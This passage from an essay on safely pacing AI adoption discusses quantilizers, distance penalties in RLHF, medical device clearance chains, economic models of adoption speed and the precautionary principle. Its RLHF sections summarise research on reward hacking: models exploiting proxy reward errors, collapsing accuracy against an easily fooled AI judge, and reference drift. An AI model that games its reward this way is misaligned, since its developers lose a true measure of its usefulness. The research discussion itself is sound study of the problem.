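Decisions made in sequence compound in the same way. If a planner picks from the best half of the options at each of ten stages, the complete plan can be up to 1,024 times as likely as under ordinary behavior, although every stage looks normal. A thousand independent decisions, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, have a 63% chance of producing at least one. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions, but it assumes that harms are independent, which is often false in an economy, where one bank's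 failure makes the next more likely.

### Is the base safe, and is this just a limit on selection?

Quantilization's guarantee depends on a safe base. If 1 in 10 ordinary decisions were disastrous, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would guarantee nothing. One reason to think ordinary decisions are safe is that people have lived with their results for a long time, which puts them inside the validated range. This is only partly convincing in an economy, because the harm an option does can depend on how many others choose it, while the proof treats *h*(*a*) as a fixed number. A trading strategy that is harmless when one fund uses it may cause a crash when ten thousand do.

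Some critics also say that a quantilizer only limits the bits of selection. Picking the better half of a set takes one bit, and picking the best 1/1,024 takes ten. An ordinary optimizer limited to about ten bits of choice would do roughly as well on any goal, so they argue that quantilization would add nothing to the old and disappointing idea of making an AI safe by restricting its output.

The equivalence seems right, but it depends on how one counts bits. If bits measure the length of a computer program, a few may be enough to specify one that does something terrible. A quantilizer based on human behavior instead counts bits by how rarely people choose an option, so something people do one time in a billion takes about 30 bits. The protection comes from this human base, which the critics' version leaves out. Their way of counting is still useful because bits add up, so ten halvings use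 ten bits whether they take a week or a decade. A regulator could stop the drift that a yearly cap allows by capping the total bits used since the last revalidation.

### Distance penalties in AI training

AI developers have used a relative of the quantilizer for years. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy, trained only on answers like those the original language model gave. So developers often subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from that original model (the reference). They usually measure the distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become.

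Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes as the distance grows. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human ratings, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. The true score first rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, it was close to *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *β* reflects how badly the proxy fails as the model moves away. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance. The training method also had a built-in penalty on moving away from a recent version of the model, which works as a rate limit. This appeared to cause less trouble than the explicit distance penalty, though Gao and colleagues did not know why.

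A KL penalty limits an average, so unlike a quantilizer, it lets a model make one rare answer vastly more likely with almost no penalty. Suppose an answer has a base probability of one in a million, and an error gives it a proxy score of a million. A model that gives this answer one time in a thousand gains about 1,000 points on average, for a KL divergence of only about 0.006. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could give it at most one time in 100,000. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If extreme errors are common enough, some models get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. If extreme errors are rare and unrelated to true quality, the penalty works. Extreme errors seemed rare enough in the open reward models they tested, though they doubted that the errors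 were unrelated to quality.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, come closest to the economic problem. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal under some ordinary pattern of behavior. They therefore define a proxy by its correlation *r* with the goal under that pattern and require nothing of it elsewhere. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone else was stuck. The true score fell from −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380. When training included a penalty for distance from ordinary driving, the true score rose to −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true goal.

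They also proved a lower bound on the true gain. In standard deviations, it is at least

(1/*r*)(proxy gain − √((1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>)*χ*<sup>2</sup>)),

where *χ*<sup>2</sup> is another measure of distance from the base, one that grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare option becomes common. For a quantilizer it equals 1/*q* − 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and proxy scores follow a bell curve. The bound then gives these results for a single choice:

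| Options kept | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Best tenth | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| Best 1/1,024 | 3.37 | −19.8 |

The last column shows worst cases, which may be very unlikely. A correlation of 0.8 is high by the standards of social statistics, yet it guarantees a gain only for very mild selection. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a tighter bound, which improves the last figure to about −16. They also trained systems against the worst true goal consistent with the correlation, and these systems had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw's method. But the correlation places no limit on the harm from behavior that never occurs in the base pattern.

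The effect of a penalty also depends on what it applies to. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated insulin dosing with a proxy that favored saving money on insulin. A policy that consistently gave slightly less insulin than usual looked ordinary at each dose, but over time it pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual doses gave results no better than ordinary treatment, while penalizing unusual combinations of dose and patient condition cut the losses by about a third. In an economy, this would favor limits on the levels that wages, employment and debt reach, as well as on individual decisions.

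### Moving the reference

Several newer papers study what happens when developers move the reference during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) includes the training version of the ten halvings. With a penalty of strength *β*, the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*<sup>*R*/*β*</sup>, where *R* is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If developers make this model the new reference and train again, the probabilities are multiplied by the same factor again. After *i* rounds the result is the same as one round with a penalty of *β*/*i*, so ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

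Actual training does not always reach the ideal, and resets sometimes did better in practice than the formula implies. On a summarization task, a small model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% for one trained with a fixed reference, and no weaker fixed penalty matched it. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets settles the model in regions where the reward model is more accurate. But in their tests on general instructions, resets did about as well as a fixed penalty for two models and worse for a third.

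Their results also show when a distance penalty is worth using. They trained a model on school math problems with a small, easily fooled AI judge as the proxy. The model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the penalty made almost no difference to that model's accuracy and lowered a smaller model's by about eight percentage points. Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, which makes sense if the proxy is that good.

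*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes "reference drift", in which the reward climbs steadily and the run looks successful while scores on separate test questions fall, typically within 100 to 300 steps. It usually advises keeping the original reference fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier, because refreshing the reference weakens the anchor. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) penalizes distance from both the original model and the current one, which in effect combines a distance limit with a rate limit. The paper reports better results than the standard method.

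Moving the reference is safer if the proxy is updated too. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, each time collecting fresh preferences on the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model on them. With this revalidation, the proxy became more reliable from round to round. Training the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked much better than using only a sample of them. Gains shrank after the third round, though, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original language model was robust, while starting from later versions often failed to repair damage from earlier rounds.

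These experiments used small models, and nearly all of them had a reliable, easily measured stand-in for the true goal, whereas an economy has no such stand-in. Still, the results suggest that a fixed base with a regularly retested proxy is a better default than a base that follows the optimizer.

### Funds that stay close to an index

Many pension funds impose a similar constraint on their investment managers. The funds choose a benchmark, such as an index of large companies, and limit tracking error, which is the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's. With a limit of 2% a year, the portfolio should finish within two percentage points of the index in roughly two years out of three, if returns follow a bell curve. Managers can pursue higher returns, but only by staying close to a portfolio whose behavior people know.

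Like a KL penalty, a tracking-error limit constrains an average, so a manager can sell insurance against rare market crashes, collect small steady premiums and show almost no tracking error until a crash comes. The limit also does nothing about the benchmark's own risk. A manager whose portfolio falls by 49% when the index halves has still complied.

The benchmark also changes over time. Most stock indexes weight companies by market value, so the shares that have risen most become a larger part of the base. At the end of the 1980s, Japanese shares made up roughly 40% of the value of the world's stock markets. A global manager with a tight limit on straying from the index had to hold many of them just before their long collapse, because staying out would have broken a rule meant to protect clients.

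### Substantial equivalence and the metal hip

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices against a moving base. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that, under a procedure called 510(k), a company can sell a new device if it shows "substantial equivalence" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The company has to show only that its device is no less safe and effective than the predicate. The new device can then serve as a predicate for the next. The oldest predicates were on sale before Congress created the system in 1976, and many had never been assessed for safety.

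Congress intended high-risk devices to go through a stricter procedure that requires clinical data, but it temporarily let them use 510(k). In December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device were still using 510(k), including hip implants in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket.

The FDA cleared one of these, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. In a 2013 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, quoted at length in the blog post *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg used FDA records to trace its ancestry back more than five decades through 95 devices. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled it worldwide that year. *Framing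 the failure of medical implants* reports that the metal surfaces of ASR hips wore against each other and released cobalt and chromium particles into patients' blood. Some patients had unexplained pain, while others felt nothing even though their hip was failing.

Differences too small for a reviewer to worry about can add up over a chain like this. If each device were 20% riskier than its predicate, seven generations would make the risk about 3.6 times as high. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* studied 77 meshes that the FDA had cleared and found a median of 33 ancestors each, spread over about seven generations, though one mesh had 165 ancestors. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that the FDA has cleared heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones, and cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on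 a predicate that was recalled.

Drift was only part of the problem in the hip case. Ardaugh and colleagues showed how long the chain was, but the quoted passages don't show how much risk each link added. Part of the problem was that the base had never been tested. Another part may have been the way parts were combined, since companies could claim equivalence to pieces of different earlier devices. A socket from one device and a ball from another may each have a good record without anyone knowing how they wear together. Similarly, a plan can be very unusual as a whole even if each step is ordinary.

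Revalidation eventually worked, but outside the clearance process. Australia's joint replacement registry reported high failure rates for ASR hips in 2007, before the FDA cleared the XL. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, write that a trial might have caught the problem, because the XL's failures were evident in the registry after nine months. The FDA did not order manufacturers to study metal-on-metal hips until May 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). Redberg told UCSF (2013) that high-risk devices should have to go through randomized trials, which even the stricter procedure does not always require. That would probably be excessive for a slightly different infusion pump. A middle course would be to let companies use short chains freely but require new clinical evidence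 after a few generations, or whenever a device differs too much from the last ancestor that was tested.

### What an economy's base could be

One candidate for the base distribution is a record of what people did before AI made many of the decisions. A regulator could collect the prices, loans, layoffs and investments that human managers chose between, say, 2010 and 2020, and how often they made each choice. An AI system running a company could then pick from the most profitable tenth of the choices that managers made in comparable situations. This would rule out much exotic behavior, but the record would also include fraud, reckless lending and other actions that were tolerable at the rate people took them, but that AI systems could take everywhere at once. Someone would first have to remove these actions from the record and cap how many firms may choose the same rare option.

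Another candidate for the base is the range of wages, employment rates, debt levels and market shares seen in past decades. The limit would then apply to where the economy ends up. This follows the insulin result and would catch harm that builds up from ordinary-looking decisions. It is harder to enforce, because no single firm controls the employment rate, and it needs a rule for deciding who has to stop when the economy reaches the edge of that range.

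Either base would block good things along with bad ones. A quantilizer cannot choose an option that its base doesn't contain, so one built on the medicine of 1900 would never have prescribed penicillin. Trials are the natural way to add new options. An option would be added once someone had tested it against the goal itself, such as patients' health or household living standards. Commercial success would not be enough, because it only measures the proxy again.

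Whoever chooses the base has a lot of power. Established companies would want one that resembles them and excludes newcomers, while AI developers would want a broad one in which almost anything counts as normal. A legislature could set the general terms and leave the records to a statistical office with no stake in the results. People would still disagree about which decade was healthy enough to serve as the base, and some would reasonably object if the standard of safety came from a period when they were poor or excluded.

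Leaving the choice of base to custom is probably worse. Regulators and courts often ask whether a firm followed normal industry practice, and firms set pay and prices by comparing themselves with competitors. As AI systems make more of these decisions, normal practice increasingly means what other AI systems did last year. The base would then move every year without anyone deciding to move it, and each firm could truthfully say it was staying close to the average. A base with a fixed date avoids this, provided the records from before the change still exist and changing the date requires evidence about how people are living.

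## How fast should a risky technology be adopted, according to economic models?

A fixed base gives an economy a safe starting point, but someone still has to decide how quickly to move away from it. Economists usually treat this as a question of when to make a choice that is hard to undo. Their main tool is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to let AI systems run its hospitals, and adoption can't be reversed. With probability 0.6, the technology is safe and brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise, it brings a net loss of 12 in each period. If the country waits one period, it will learn whether the technology is safe.

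Deploying now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 a period on average, or 2.4 in total. If the country waits, it gets nothing in the first period and then deploys only if the technology is safe, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, or 3.6 more than deploying now. Deploying now has a positive expected value when the probability of safety is above about 55%, but it beats waiting only above about 71%. If the country could switch the systems off after one bad period, deploying now would be worth 1.2 + 6 = 7.2, which is more than waiting is worth.

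Now suppose a private firm makes the decision. It has the odds right and gets the whole benefit, but other people bear half of the harm, so the firm loses only 6 per period from a bad outcome. Deploying now is worth 2 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6) = 7.2 to the firm and waiting is worth 6, so it deploys at once.

In the 1980s and 1990s, economists applied the idea of option value to business investment. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) reviews their work and repeats a later warning that a delay has option value only if a real decision follows it. If the government in the example would approve the systems next year regardless of the evidence, waiting would be worth only 1.2.

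### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

In the example, people learn just by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that people can also learn about by using it more widely. Wider use risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, but waiting to learn more delays the benefits if the technology is good.

A country would learn different things from using AI tutors in 1% of its schools for ten years than from using them in half its schools for one year, and neither would clearly teach it more. Some effects may appear only after wide use over a long time, for example when a whole generation of tutored children starts work. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this, and for new evidence that changes how earlier results should be interpreted.

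In the model, a firm chooses the scale of the technology at each date and can never reduce it. The world is either in a good state, where every increase in scale benefits society, or in a bad state, where every increase harms it. If society's payoff is *v*, the firm's payoff is *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing convex function with *g*(0) = 0, so the firm gives more weight to gains, relative to losses, than society does. The firm in the hospital example has a payoff of this kind, since it gets all of the gain of 10 but only half of the loss of 12. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know what else the firm has learned or exactly how skewed the firm's incentives are.

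The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or bans, and wants the rule with the best worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and whatever *g* is. That rule is an adaptive speed limit. She works out how she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own evidence. At each date, the firm may expand up to that scale without charge, but no further. The cap changes when new evidence changes her plan. In the hospital example, the cap is zero in the first period, and in the second it is full scale if the technology is safe and zero if it isn't.

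Despite its name, this rule caps scale at each date, so a firm that has stayed well below the cap for years may expand to it all at once. The cap changes with the evidence and rises faster when favorable evidence arrives faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case than the cap. The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can do better than the regulator running the technology herself. The cap never does worse than that, because a firm that stops short of it must have a reason, such as bad news or a wish to keep its options open. The firm is keener on expansion than society is, so any reason for the firm to hold back is at least as good a reason for society to hold back. For example, if the firm's private tests lower the probability of safety to 0.3, the firm would lose 1.2 a period by deploying the technology, and society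 would lose 5.4.

A tax does not guarantee this. In the example, a charge of just over 1.2 on early deployment would make the firm wait. A firm that bore only a quarter of the harm would need a charge of more than 3.6, and a firm that stood to gain 100 a period where society gained 10 would deploy early under either charge. The cap would prevent all three firms from deploying early.

But the cap also limits a firm that has good evidence the technology is safe. If the firm knew this for certain, deploying at once would be worth 20 to society, and the cap would reduce this to 10. Under a moderate tax, the firm would pay and go ahead. A regulator who understood the firm's incentives well might therefore do better on average with a tax, even though the worst outcome under a tax is worse than under a cap.

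The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to her rule. A firm might speed up or hold back to influence her next decision. She might also abandon the rule if she learns that the danger behind it cannot occur, or if so much of the technology is in use that enforcement no longer seems worthwhile. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, after any history, no alternative for the remaining periods would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. They prove that, if scale can take only a finite number of values, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst case.

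Every rule with the best worst case must have the same cap and must let the firm reach it without a net penalty. The rules can differ only in what happens below the cap. One might pay the firm a bonus for each step toward the cap, but the bonus could keep the firm going despite private doubts, so the regulator would later want to abolish it. The adaptive speed limit has nothing below the cap to abolish, which is a practical advantage because one government can rarely bind the next.

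Waiting may also give people time to make a technology safer, through research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this by letting a harmful technology become safe at a rate that doesn't increase with the technology's scale, and both results still hold.

Several of the model's assumptions are strong. It assumes that scale never falls, although firms can withdraw many AI products. It includes only one firm, so nobody has to divide the cap among rivals, and one firm's caution never leaves room for another to expand. The regulator in the model can observe scale and enforce a limit on it, but the scale of AI in a real economy depends on the number of users, the tasks they hand over and the authority the systems have, and these are hard to combine into one number. With only two states, the model also leaves out a technology that helps up to a point and then does harm, the typical pattern in extremal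 Goodhart.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose no figure for the cap and leave open who should set it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a lot.

### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that learns about a new technology's risk only by waiting. The economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, but each year without one makes a disaster less likely. If it happens, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

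A planner who wants the most output, net of damage, lets a sector adopt once its potential damage per unit of the new technology's quality is below a threshold *L*. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well,

*L* = 1 + (*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)[(1 − *e*<sup>−*q*</sup>)/(*μλη*) − *e*<sup>−*q*</sup>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>)].

Here *ρ* is the discount rate, *g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>O</sub> are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, and *q* is the logarithm of the ratio of their qualities. *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is its yearly arrival rate if it is coming, and *η* is the probability that a sector cannot switch back. As *μ* falls and *q* rises, the threshold rises and more sectors adopt the new technology.

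In their example the discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows at 2% a year, and the two technologies start out equally good. The probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average. Half of the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The formula then gives these shares of sectors using the new technology:

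| Years from the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes a little over 40 years if the technology improves more slowly and almost 60 if it improves faster. Adoption of the faster-improving technology is ahead at first, because it soon becomes much better than the old one, but later falls behind because its potential damage also grows faster. Delay also sacrifices relatively little, since growth of 3.8% almost cancels a discount rate of 4%, and the technology's output a century from now counts for about 82% as much as its output today. An irreversible disaster would do damage in all those later years.

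This result is fragile because it requires damage to grow in step with the technology's power and to outweigh the benefits in every sector. If the new technology would still be worth using in some sectors after a disaster, faster growth can call for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also emphasize how uncertain the parameters are.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms ignore part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early, and sectors sometimes adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the regulator would need to know a lot about each sector. A single tax rate works only if the sectors where the technology is most dangerous to society are also those where it is most dangerous to the firms themselves. Otherwise it may be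 better to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leave the rest free. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, a term that usually means a small supervised trial.

Firms may also have reasons of their own to wait. Tewari, a venture investor, models a company choosing between full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. If a system installed today would benefit from only a small part of next year's improvements, faster progress makes waiting more attractive. A pilot is better than waiting if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. But the company in this model counts only its own profits, so any protection it gives others is accidental.

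### When people can learn only by using the technology

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that the case for delay depends on "lab learning", in which evidence about harms arrives whether or not anyone uses AI. In his two-period model, people can learn about harms only by using AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

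In the hospital example, suppose instead that waiting teaches nothing. If adoption is reversible, deploying everywhere now is worth 7.2, while waiting is worth only 1.2. Accepting a loss at first can even make sense. With a benefit of *b*, damage of *d* and a discount factor of *β*, full adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below (1 + *β*)*b*/(*d* + *βb*). Here *b* is 10, *d* is 22 (which gives the net loss of 12) and *β* is 1, so the limit is 62.5%. If adoption taught nothing either, the limit would be about 45%.

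If adoption is irreversible, a partial step is best. Let *x* be the share of hospitals that adopt in the first period. The total value is

1.2(1 + *x*) + 4.8*x*(1 − *x*).

The first term is what the country would get if it learned nothing. The second is the value of the information, which is the chance of discovering harm, 0.4*x*, times the loss of 12 avoided in the remaining 1 − *x* of hospitals. The best first step is to adopt in 62.5% of hospitals, which is worth about 3.1 in total, compared with 2.4 for adopting everywhere at once and 1.2 for waiting. If the chance of harm were 50%, so that adoption lost money on average, a first step of about 42% would still be very slightly better than never adopting.

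These steps are large because Gans assumes that a trial half the size is half as likely to reveal the harm. Small trials are often more informative than that. If the chance of revealing the harm equaled the square root of the share of hospitals in the trial, so that a trial in a quarter of hospitals would reveal it half the time, the best first step would fall to 44% and the total value would rise to about 3.5.

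The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works for products like drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. It works less well when people change their behavior in response to AI. A short test in a school might show only that students lose motivation, and miss the better ways of learning that appear later. Most questions about whether profit or output still tracks welfare involve such changes in behavior, so people probably have to move somewhat beyond the validated range to answer them. Gans's model gives a good reason to do that, but not to move the whole economy there if the change is irreversible. He also wants governments to fund AI designs that the market neglects, so that people have an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful.

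### Slower change for the sake of workers

In the models discussed so far, slow adoption helps because nobody knows whether the technology is safe. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) makes a case for slow adoption that would hold even if everyone knew exactly what the technology would do.

In their model, a new technology can do certain jobs, and it gets cheaper over time. Wages in those jobs fall to what the technology costs. Workers leave for other jobs at a steady rate, and in the long run everyone is better off, but people who are still waiting to move may lose a lot. A tax on the technology keeps their wages up in the meantime. The best tax rate is

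*τ* = Σ (*W*/*m*)(*χ*/*χ̄* − 1)(−*ε*),

where the sum is over groups of workers. *W* is a group's total wages, *m* is spending on the technology, *χ* is the social value of an extra dollar for that group, and *χ̄* is the average of this value over everyone. The last term, *ε*, is the percentage change in the group's wage when use of the technology rises by 1%.

Suppose the displaced group's total wages equal spending on the technology, an extra dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average person, and a 1% increase in the technology's use lowers their wage by 0.4%. The group then adds 8 percentage points to the tax (1 × 0.2 × 0.4). Once half of them have left and spending on the technology has doubled, the group adds only 2 points if nothing else has changed, and the tax is zero once everyone has left.

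Lehr and Restrepo applied this to the automation of routine jobs in the United States after 1985 and to competition from Chinese imports after 1991. Earlier research had found that routine workers' wages fell 16% behind those of similar workers by 2007. Workers in an average industry exposed to Chinese imports lost half a year's pay in total between 1992 and 2007. Losses this large imply that few workers managed to move to other work.

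| | Routine jobs | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers who move each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Best tax at the start | 7–16% | 6–15% |
| Welfare change for displaced workers without the tax | −1% to −3% | −10% to −12% |
| Gain to them from the tax | 2–4 points | 1–3 points |
| Cost to other workers | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points |

The tax ranges come from the paper's detailed results, while its introduction gives narrower ranges of 7.5–10% and 5–10%. The exact figure depends on whether workers can save, borrow and share risks. If they can save, the best policy holds back the new technology almost completely for four or five years, then phases it in. This has the same effect as announcing the technology years ahead, so that workers have time to save and look for other jobs. If the tax makes people less eager to move, it should end sooner.

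When Lehr and Restrepo halved the speed at which the technology improved in their model, average welfare fell by 0.42% in the case of routine jobs and 0.05% in the case of Chinese imports, even with no tax in place. Slower invention makes every use of the technology more expensive and raises no revenue, whereas a small tax discourages only the barely profitable uses and raises money that the government can hand out. If the concern is workers' adjustment, this favors limits on deployment over limits on development.

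Payments targeted at the people who lost out would be better than a temporary tax or broader benefits, but governments struggle to identify those people. The American program for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one extra cent for every dollar of income lost to trade disruption. In the model, broader benefits are poorly targeted because most recipients have lost nothing. That would be less of a problem if AI displaced a large part of the workforce. The model also assumes that displaced workers can move to undisrupted jobs. If AI eventually took over those jobs too, a temporary tax would only delay the losses.

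### Colombia in 1990, and the cost of announcing reform

Lehr and Restrepo also applied their formula to Colombia, which cut its average tariff on manufactured imports from 40% to about 13% between 1990 and 1992. Imports rose from 10% of national income in 1989 to 15% in 1993, but only about 3% of workers in the newly exposed industries left each year. By the formula, the best policy would have cut tariffs at once to between 6% and 14% above their final level, then lowered them slowly, so that they were still 1% to 5% above it in 2020. Colombia's speed would have been right only if 20% of those workers had left each year.

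The actual reform raised other workers' welfare by 2.4% and lowered that of displaced workers, 3.4% of the workforce, by 10–12%. A slower reform would have reduced the displaced workers' loss by 1 to 2 percentage points and everyone else's gain by 0.1 to 0.2 points. If each worker counts equally, slowing the reform lowers total welfare, so the case for doing so depends on giving extra weight to people who have already lost a lot.

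Mussa (1984), in *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization*, had already given such income losses as a general reason for moving gradually to free trade. But gradual reform also has drawbacks. Auernheimer and George (1997), in *Shock Versus Gradualism in Models of Rational Expectations*, compared removing a tariff at once, as a surprise, with removing it gradually on a published schedule. The schedule distorts people's decisions about when to spend and save. For instance, someone who knows that imported cars will be cheaper in three years has a reason to keep his old car. If the schedule is too long, the losses from these distortions can exceed the total gains from free trade. A published timetable for relaxing limits on AI could similarly lead firms to delay useful investment.

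Both results change if people doubt that the reform will last. *Credibility, Real Interest Rates, and the Optimal Speed of Trade Liberalization* models a government that may have to abandon free trade if it runs out of foreign currency. In the model, these doubts distort the economy more if the government opens trade all at once, so a gradual reform is better and more likely to succeed. Colombia's leaders had planned a gradual reform but concluded that a fast one was better, because they worried that firms wouldn't believe in a gradual reform and that politics might stop it halfway.

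### When the regulator's own measure is wrong

Waiting was worth 6 in the hospital example because one period was enough to learn the truth. If the government instead judges by a proxy, such as the number of patients treated, that misses the harm a fraction *m* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 4.8*m*. If *m* is above 0.75, waiting is worth less than the 2.4 from deploying now, because the country gives up a period's benefits and learns too little in return.

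In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator may be wrong about which state the world is in, but she knows exactly what society gains or loses in each. If her formula for social welfare is a bad proxy, the theorems guarantee the best worst case for the proxy rather than for welfare itself. She could include the proxy's failure in the bad state, and learning from evidence outside the proxy would then be a form of revalidation.

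In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner knows the welfare formula and notices a disaster as soon as it happens. In their example, 40 years without a disaster lower its probability from 20% to about 3%. If the usual measures would miss half of all possible disasters, the correct probability would be about 12%, and it would never fall below 11%, however long the planner waited. Meanwhile, the planner would be letting more sectors adopt the technology. Gans's case for faster adoption has the same weakness, since his model assumes that full adoption is certain to reveal any harm. If nobody is measuring the right thing, a country that adopts faster takes the risk without learning whether the technology is harmful.

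Lehr and Restrepo come closest to allowing for an imperfect measure. Welfare in their model depends almost entirely on consumption, but they found no reliable data on how automation or Chinese imports had changed it. They estimated the changes from incomes under four different assumptions about saving and risk, so the taxes they calculate cover wide ranges. Even so, a worker who lost a trade he loved but could buy as much as before would be no worse off in their model.

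Rapid AI adoption could itself make output a less reliable measure of economic health. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) calls the gap between the growth of output and the growth of labor income "Ghost GDP". If output grew by 6% in a year and total wages by 1%, the gap would be 5 points. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for roughly 59% of consumer spending and include many of the office workers most exposed to AI, so spending could weaken while output still looked healthy. Chen calls this a stress test, not a forecast, and new kinds of work might close the gap. But a regulator who had tied an adaptive speed limit to output would respond to such growth by raising the cap just as wages fell behind. Tying the limit to household income and spending would avoid that error, though the data might take longer to arrive.

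## What does the precautionary principle require, and is it coherent?

Most models of the best speed require a probability that the technology is harmful. For many new technologies, no estimate is widely accepted, so people argue about what to do in the meantime and who has to produce the evidence. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for this situation. Under all of them, lack of proof of harm does not justify leaving a serious risk unregulated, but they differ a lot in what else they require.

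### Three versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where damage might be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

Six years later, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* does not require the possible harm to be serious or irreversible, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. It also requires the decision to be open and democratic and to consider alternatives, including doing nothing.

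The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turned the principle into a procedure. Officials identify a possible harm and ask scientists to assess it as fully as they can. If too much remains uncertain, politicians decide whether to act. Any measure must be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen, treat similar cases alike, fit with earlier measures, and rest on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. A ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but funding research or warning the public can also count as precaution. A measure stays in force while the evidence is incomplete and the risk seems too high, and officials must review it as new evidence arrives.

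| | Rio | Wingspread | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | A possible harm that scientists cannot assess with enough certainty |
| Response | No delaying of cost-effective measures because of uncertainty | Precautionary measures | A proportional measure or none, with regular review |
| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On whoever proposes the activity | On producers of drugs, pesticides and food additives, and on others case by case |

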